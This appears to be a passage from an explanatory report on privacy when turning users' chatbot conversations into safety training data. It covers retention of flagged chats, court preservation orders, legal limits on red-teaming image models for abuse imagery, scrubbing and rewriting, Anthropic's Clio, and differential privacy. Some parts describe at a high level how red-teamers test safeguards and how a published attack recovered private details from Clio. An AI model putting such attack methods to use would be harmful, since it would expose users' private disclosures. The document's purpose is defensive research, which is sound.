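Flagging also affects how long the company keeps a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The company could therefore still have the scores for the teacher's message five years after deleting the message itself. Describing suicidal thoughts doesn't necessarily break any rule, but a filter could flag her message by mistake.

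Deleting an ordinary chat stops Anthropic from using it in future training, but does not affect training already under way or finished models. Anthropic does not say clearly whether deleting a flagged chat also stops its use for training.

### Deleted chats and a court order

A court can also order a company to keep conversations longer than it promised. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, both of which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

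OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but the chats it had already saved remained available for the case. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspapers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, not information about anyone's mental health, but the conversations of people whose only connection to the case was using ChatGPT still became part of the evidence.

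The order exposed a weakness in any promise to delete chats, although it wasn't about training and didn't permit OpenAI to train on the chats it preserved. Companies, including Anthropic, commonly reserve the right in their privacy policies to keep data when the law requires it, and users can't predict when that will happen. The only reliable protection is for the company not to have the text when an order arrives. If a safety team keeps flagged chats for years in case they prove useful, a court could later order the company to hand them over.

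### Material that developers may not use

Building a dataset of child sexual abuse material is illegal, regardless of users' consent or privacy settings. In the United States, knowingly possessing such images is a federal crime. A provider that discovers them on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve them for a year for investigators. The provider can't pass the images to annotators or put them in a training set.

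Developers can still teach a model to refuse requests for such images by training it on written requests paired with refusals. They need legal advice even for this, because some countries, including Canada, also prohibit certain written material.

Testing an image model is more difficult because red-teamers ordinarily check a safeguard by trying to get past it, and here a successful attempt would create an illegal image. US federal law had no exception for such tests in 2025. One workaround is to test separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes. If it can do both, the developer has reason to suspect it could combine them.

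In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce images of child sexual abuse, under conditions on how they handle the results. The amendment would protect testers from prosecution for authorised tests, but it would not allow them to collect images for training.

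The EU has increased the need for a lawful way to run such tests, because developers may have to show that their safeguards work. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) describes a ban that the Council and Parliament both supported in their draft amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban covers systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material and systems whose inadequate safeguards make misuse for that purpose reasonably foreseeable. The amendments entered into force in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the ban applies from December 2, 2026.

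### Should an opt-out cover flagged conversations?

The best argument for a safety exception to users' opt-outs is that people who misuse a model have the most reason to opt out. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 200 contain an attack tactic that the developer hasn't seen before. If 10% of ordinary users opt out, the developer loses little. But if 70% of the attackers do, only 60 of the 200 examples remain, and the missing ones probably come from the most careful attackers. An unconditional opt-out would then exclude the prompts that safety training needs most. The outcome also matters to people who had no setting to choose, such as a flatmate whose messages a user wants to read.

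The argument against the exception is that it takes away choice where people need it most. A user who opts out can keep her conversations about recipes out of training, but not those about suicidal thoughts. She may never learn that a filter flagged her, and the same is true of a novelist flagged by mistake. People who know about the exception may decide not to tell a chatbot that they are in danger. They would then miss out on help, and the developer would have less to learn from.

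EU law strengthens this objection. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out among its mitigating measures, and an opt-out with a safety exception doesn't qualify, so a company that relies on legitimate interest would need other safeguards to compensate. To use the teacher's message, it would also need an exception under Article 9, which a sentence in a privacy policy doesn't provide.

The worry about attackers who opt out applies to malware, fraud and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It barely applies to the teacher, who isn't trying to defeat a safety system and whose intentions can't be inferred from her decision to opt out. A company could exempt deliberate attacks from the opt-out, use those chats only to train its internal guard models, and delete them after a fixed period. For conversations about self-harm, it could respect the opt-out and rely on volunteers, or on clinicians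 who write realistic examples.

The distinction would be imperfect, because the company has to read some private messages to decide which kind of conversation a flagged message belongs to. But it doesn't have to train on all of them.

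## Removing identities and generating private substitutes

A developer that uses people's conversations can limit what others learn about those people by removing identifying details, having a model rewrite or summarise each conversation, or training a generator to write substitutes with a mathematical bound on what these reveal. Stronger protection usually means losing more of the unusual prompts needed for good coverage.

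### Finding and replacing names and numbers

Scrubbing software first looks for identifying details. It uses fixed patterns to find those with a regular form, such as email addresses, and a trained model to find names and street addresses, which have no fixed form. It then replaces each one with a placeholder such as ⟨name⟩ or an invented detail of the same kind. Invented details also help hide any real name the detector misses, because readers can't easily tell it from the invented names around it.

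Even a detector with a low miss rate can leave identifying details in many prompts. Suppose it finds 98% of these details and each prompt contains five. It finds all five in about 90% of prompts, so in a dataset of 10,000, around 960 prompts still expose something. In a 2023 result cited by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 far outperformed the automatic tools of the time but still missed some personal information in more than 20% of documents in an anonymisation benchmark. Current detectors may well do better, but a developer should measure the miss rate on its own users' prompts, which include slang and misspellings.

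A perfect detector would still leave details that identify someone only in context, such as the minibus accident in the Eastmere teacher's message or the invented medicines that Zhao and colleagues planted in patient records. Training the open model gpt-oss-20b on records scrubbed with Privacy Filter, a detector OpenAI released in 2026, ranked slightly worse for overall privacy than training it on the original records. The researchers suggest that identical placeholders may make the rest of a record easier to learn, though they didn't see this pattern in every experiment.

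Scrubbing can also remove details an annotator needs. "How do I read ⟨person⟩'s messages?" could be about a flatmate or a nine-year-old child, and "I've taken ⟨number⟩ tablets" could describe a normal dose or an overdose. More informative placeholders, such as ⟨own child, under 10⟩, would help, but every detail they keep narrows down who could have written the prompt.

### Rewriting the whole text

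A language model can replace details that no detector looks for. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared two instructions for rewriting patient records. The first was to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact. The second was to replace anything rare or distinctive with a plausible invented value and leave common information alone. In their example, the paraphrase kept the patient's name, address and planted medicine. The privacy-aware version changed the name, date of birth and address, and replaced the planted medicine with an existing drug.

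The researchers then trained two open models on each version of the records. They measured leakage as the probability a model gave to the planted medicine, both when completing the record and when answering a question about the patient. Privacy-aware rewriting leaked less than plain paraphrasing for every rewriting model tested, and in most cases the trained model also predicted new records better. More capable rewriting models generally protected patients better, and GPT-5.5 did best.

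These results come from one random seed and artificial records, and most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. Rewriting has no formal privacy guarantee, and if another company runs the rewriting model, that company still receives the original text.

Checking the rewritten text can only partly replace training a model on it. When a language model rated the rewritten records for privacy, its ratings closely matched the leakage measured after training (a rank correlation of 0.89). But its quality ratings were misleading, because records it rated higher tended to produce less capable models (−0.64).

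Safety data has a further problem, because the rare detail may be the whole point of the example. If a user asks how to obtain an unusual poison and the rewriting model turns it into aspirin, the user is safer but the example is useless. The instruction has to separate details about the person from details about the harm. For the teacher's message, a good rewrite might be:

> I'm a teacher and I was in a serious accident a few months ago. Since then I keep thinking about ending my life.

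A prompt with its identifying details removed can fit many people, and an annotator can still give it the right label. Separating those details from the harm is harder when the harm is itself personal, as when someone describes a plan to stalk a particular colleague at a particular workplace.

### Clio: summaries instead of conversations

Sometimes a developer only needs to know what kinds of request its dataset lacks. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find such patterns without having people read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

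1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The teacher's message might become "seeks support for suicidal thoughts after an accident".
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

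Anthropic's definition of private information includes facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people. A description of "survivors of the Eastmere accident" should therefore fail the last check even though it names nobody.

In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no group with private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

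Clio produces a map of topics rather than training prompts, but annotators can use the map to decide what to write. Anthropic compared Clio's groups of conversations with the decisions of its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestrained role play on sensitive themes. A developer could write harmless examples that resemble the wrongly flagged conversations and harmful examples that resemble the missed ones, without copying any user's words.

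However, Anthropic uses weaker protections when it runs Clio for safety enforcement. It turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

Clio also has no formal guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of artificial target conversations. They report that Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use it. External auditors for the pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Testing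 cannot easily settle the disagreement, because a system that has resisted every known attack may still fail against a new one.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a record, whatever attack they use. Suppose *D* is a collection of prompts that includes the teacher's message, and *D′* is the same collection without it. *M* is a randomised procedure, such as training a model, and *S* is any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every *S*,

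P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The same inequality must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. When δ is zero, which is called pure differential privacy, including the teacher's message can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

If an attacker suspects that the teacher's message was in the collection, seeing the result can multiply the odds that it was by at most the same factor, e^ε.

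| ε | e^ε | Highest belief after starting at 1% | Highest belief after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 6 | 403 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee alone would not prevent an attacker from going from a vague suspicion to near certainty. This is the worst case, and real attackers usually learn much less.

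The other parameter, δ, allows for cases in which the factor doesn't hold. It must be tiny, because a procedure that published each of 180,000 prompts with a probability of 1 in 180,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/180,000, yet on average it would expose one person's prompt in full. Yu and colleagues set δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would reduce the average number of exposed prompts to 0.09.

In ordinary training, an unusual prompt can change a model's parameters much more than a routine one. To limit this influence in private training, the software calculates each example's proposed change separately and scales it down if it exceeds a fixed size. If the limit is 1 and the teacher's message would have produced a change of size 7, the software reduces it to 1. It then adds random noise to the combined change to hide each example's remaining influence.

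In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models trained this way at ε = 8 still protected the planted medicines even when a record appeared 64 times. But they predicted medical records less well than most of the other trained models.

### Protecting a prompt or protecting a person

The definition depends on what counts as one record. Many experiments count each prompt as a record, but one person may write dozens of prompts. Suppose the teacher writes 20 messages and the developer uses pure differential privacy with ε = 1 for each message. Removing one message can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e, so removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee for all 20 messages together is therefore ε = 20, which is too weak to be useful.

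The same arithmetic applies to duplicates, so a record that appears 64 times at ε = 8 has a formal bound of ε = 512. For the medicines that stayed protected at that level, private training worked better in practice than its guarantee required.

A developer can protect a user as a whole by defining *D′* as the collection without any of that user's prompts. The developer then has to limit how many prompts each user contributes, and either keep very few or add much more noise. User-level protection matters for safety data because someone in a crisis may return to the same subject repeatedly, and a guarantee for each prompt is weakest for the people who have disclosed the most.

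### Writing substitutes for users' prompts

Yu and colleagues used differential privacy to replace real prompts with synthetic ones before annotators saw the data. Their private data was about 180,000 English instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

They began with Meta's LLaMA 13B, whose original training data predates the collection, so it couldn't already have been trained on the prompts. They fine-tuned it privately to write instructions like the users' and used it to generate a million. Generating more samples doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because anything computed from a private result without going back to the original data keeps the same guarantee.

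The generated instructions still had the wrong mix of topics. To correct it, the researchers grouped them into 1,000 clusters of similar instructions and counted how many real instructions were closest to each cluster. One popular cluster contained Python programming questions. The counts form a histogram of what users ask about. Because a count could reveal whether someone's prompt was included, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each one. They then sampled synthetic instructions from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

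This correction added little privacy loss, raising the overall ε only from 5.94 to 5.98, because the researchers used the real data just once for the histogram but many times during training. The synthetic instructions' MAUVE score rose from 0.912 to 0.975. MAUVE measures the similarity between two collections of text, with 1 being a perfect match.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote answers to the instructions, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA model's responses to those of a model trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks.

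| Training instructions | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy protection | none | 68.9% |
| Real, with private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, original mix of topics | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, corrected mix | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, corrected mix | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, corrected mix, 300,000 instructions | 5.98 | 68.1% |

All but the last row use 180,000 instructions. The substitutes came within about a point of the real instructions, and correcting the mix helped more than doubling ε did. The paper's headline improvement of 8.6% compares 300,000 corrected instructions with 180,000 uncorrected ones; at equal size, the improvement is 8.1%. Training privately on real instructions did worse, probably because the answers, which are much longer than the instructions, then needed protection too.

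The researchers also planted invented phone numbers and addresses in the private data. When given the text that preceded them, a generator trained without privacy protection reproduced all four that appeared 10 or 100 times. The private generators reproduced none, either in that test or in 100,000 freely generated instructions. The test was small, but its results are consistent with the theory.

For safety fine-tuning, the main advantage of substitutes is that annotators never have to see a real prompt. They would label an invented message about suicidal thoughts, and only the private training software would process the teacher's own message. But the experiment tested general helpfulness, so it doesn't show that the substitutes preserve harmful requests or attack tactics.

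A private generator could learn plain harmful requests but lose the tactics used to disguise them, because disguised requests are often long stories. Longer prompts tend to produce larger changes during training, so the size limit cuts those changes more. When Yu and colleagues set a low limit, the generator wrote shorter instructions.

### Private preference data

A preference pair can reveal both what someone asked and which answer they preferred. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) proposes DPPrefSyn, a method that protects both.

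An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of about a thousand numbers. The software subtracts the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list to describe numerically what the annotator preferred. It privately compresses each difference to 20 numbers and sorts the results into five clusters. One cluster might contain people who like simple explanations and another people who like technical detail. The software then privately trains a small reward model for each cluster.

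The researchers then stop using the private prompts and have an ordinary language model write five answers to each public prompt. They pick a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and use its reward model to score the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with ε = 2, the small model Pythia-2.8B reached a win rate of 56.5% against the dataset's preferred answers. It reached 37.0% when trained privately on the real pairs and 38.7% when trained on them without privacy protection.

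Adding privacy can't make data better, and much of the improvement comes from the language model that writes the answers. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, private training on the real pairs gave a win rate of 6.1%, and DPPrefSyn gave 11.9%. When Gao and Yang let private training use answers from the same language model, it reached 9.5%, closing more than half of the gap. The choice of that model can also reverse the result. With answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on real pairs for two of the three other models tested. A useful control would be to choose among the five answers at random, to show how much the private preferences contribute.

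The method did well against an attack designed to detect whether a pair was in the private data. The attack scored about 51 on a scale where 50 is guessing, compared with 62 to 70 against models trained privately on the real pairs. It also scored about 51 without the privacy noise, so most of the practical protection seems to come from never training the final model on the private text.

The formal guarantee has two problems, both easy to correct. The researchers set δ to one divided by the number of pairs, the level at which the careless procedure above could expose one record on average. The published algorithm also uses the exact size of each cluster, which the privacy proof doesn't account for. Adding noise to the sizes would hardly change the output, because every cluster the method keeps has at least 1,500 pairs.

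Privacy protections don't correct wrong labels either. The audit of Anthropic's harmless data found that many of its "chosen" answers were harmful, and a private reward model trained on them could learn to prefer harmful answers.

### How noise hides a rare threat

Differential privacy requires the result to be nearly the same whether or not any one record is present. This protects the teacher, but it also means that the only prompt showing a new attack can barely change the result. The table shows this effect on the vote totals in Yu and colleagues' method, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a synthetic dataset as large as the real one.

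| Real prompts in the cluster | Noisy total, 95% of the time | Chance that the total is zero or less |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 19,980 to 20,020 | practically none |
| 180 | 160 to 200 | practically none |
| 20 | 0 to 40 | 2% |
| 5 | −15 to 25 | 31% |
| 0 | −20 to 20 | 50% |

The noise changes the count for a cluster of 20,000 prompts by about 0.1% at most. A cluster of five has nearly a one-in-three chance of disappearing, because the method draws nothing from a cluster whose noisy total is zero or negative. Because negative totals become zero, a cluster with five real prompts gets about seven synthetic ones on average and a cluster with none gets about four, so the developer can hardly tell a rare threat from an empty topic.

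Protecting users who each wrote 20 prompts on one subject would require a standard deviation of 200. The average cluster has only 180 prompts, so even ordinary topics would be hard to detect.

A rare threat may be lost before anyone counts votes. The clusters consist of synthetic prompts, so a threat gets one only if the generator produces prompts about it. Suppose five users ask about an unfamiliar way to misuse a laboratory chemical, and the generator never produces anything similar. Their five votes go to the nearest existing cluster, perhaps chemistry homework, and the developer gets five more homework questions.

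When ε is small, no algorithm can reliably reproduce a threat that appears in only five prompts. Suppose a generator trained without those five prompts would have a 0.1% chance of writing about the threat. With pure differential privacy at ε = 1, including all five can raise that chance by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148, to about 15%. At ε = 6, the definition would allow the threat to appear with near certainty, so the loss at that setting comes from the method, and better methods could reduce it.

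DPPrefSyn uses a different cut-off, discarding any cluster with less than a ninth of the data, or about 17,900 of Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. Because the clusters describe preferences rather than topics, this doesn't directly delete a harm category. But if annotators want unusually cautious answers about biological weapons, that preference will never get its own reward model.

### Putting rare threats back

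The simplest remedy is for experts to write the missing cases. A virologist or a fraud investigator can write realistic requests without reading anyone's conversations, so this uses none of the privacy budget. But specialists' time is scarce, and K2's experts relied on a much larger team to expand their seed prompts. Experts can also cover only the threats they can imagine, and the case of the five users with the unfamiliar chemical matters because nobody had imagined it.

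Public prompts use none of the privacy budget. Gao and Yang used about 74,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF for their experiment on Anthropic's data, so they could use the whole budget on preferences. But the synthetic dataset can then contain only threats that are already in the public collection. The dataset can also suffer if the public prompts differ from users' real instructions. FLAN scored 0.124 for similarity to those instructions, compared with 0.975 for the private substitutes. Some public collections, including WildChat and ToxicChat, consist of real users' messages, so a developer who uses them protects its own users by relying on other people's disclosures.

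A developer can also set a minimum number of examples for each harm category instead of copying the real mix of topics. This causes no additional privacy loss if the developer chooses the minimums without looking at the private data. It helps only with threats that the generator can already write about.

When a threat appears in only a few conversations, someone may have to read them. Under access controls like those for Clio's safety runs, one authorised analyst could identify the tactic and write new prompts that use it with a different story and different people. Those few users would lose the formal privacy guarantee, and the analyst could carry over an identifying detail by mistake. But this exposes far fewer people than sending every flagged conversation to annotators, and it is much easier to justify for a new attack on a model's safeguards than for a message about suicidal thoughts.

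Before relying on private substitutes for users' prompts, a developer can test what the substitutes leave out by planting invented prompts in the private data, much as researchers plant phone numbers to test for leaks. It could add an invented attack tactic 5, 50 and 500 times, naming a different invented person each time, and search the synthetic prompts for both the tactic and the people. None of the people should appear, however many copies were added. The smallest number of copies at which the tactic appears shows roughly how common a threat must be for the synthetic prompts to include it. Experts still have to write prompts for rarer threats by hand.
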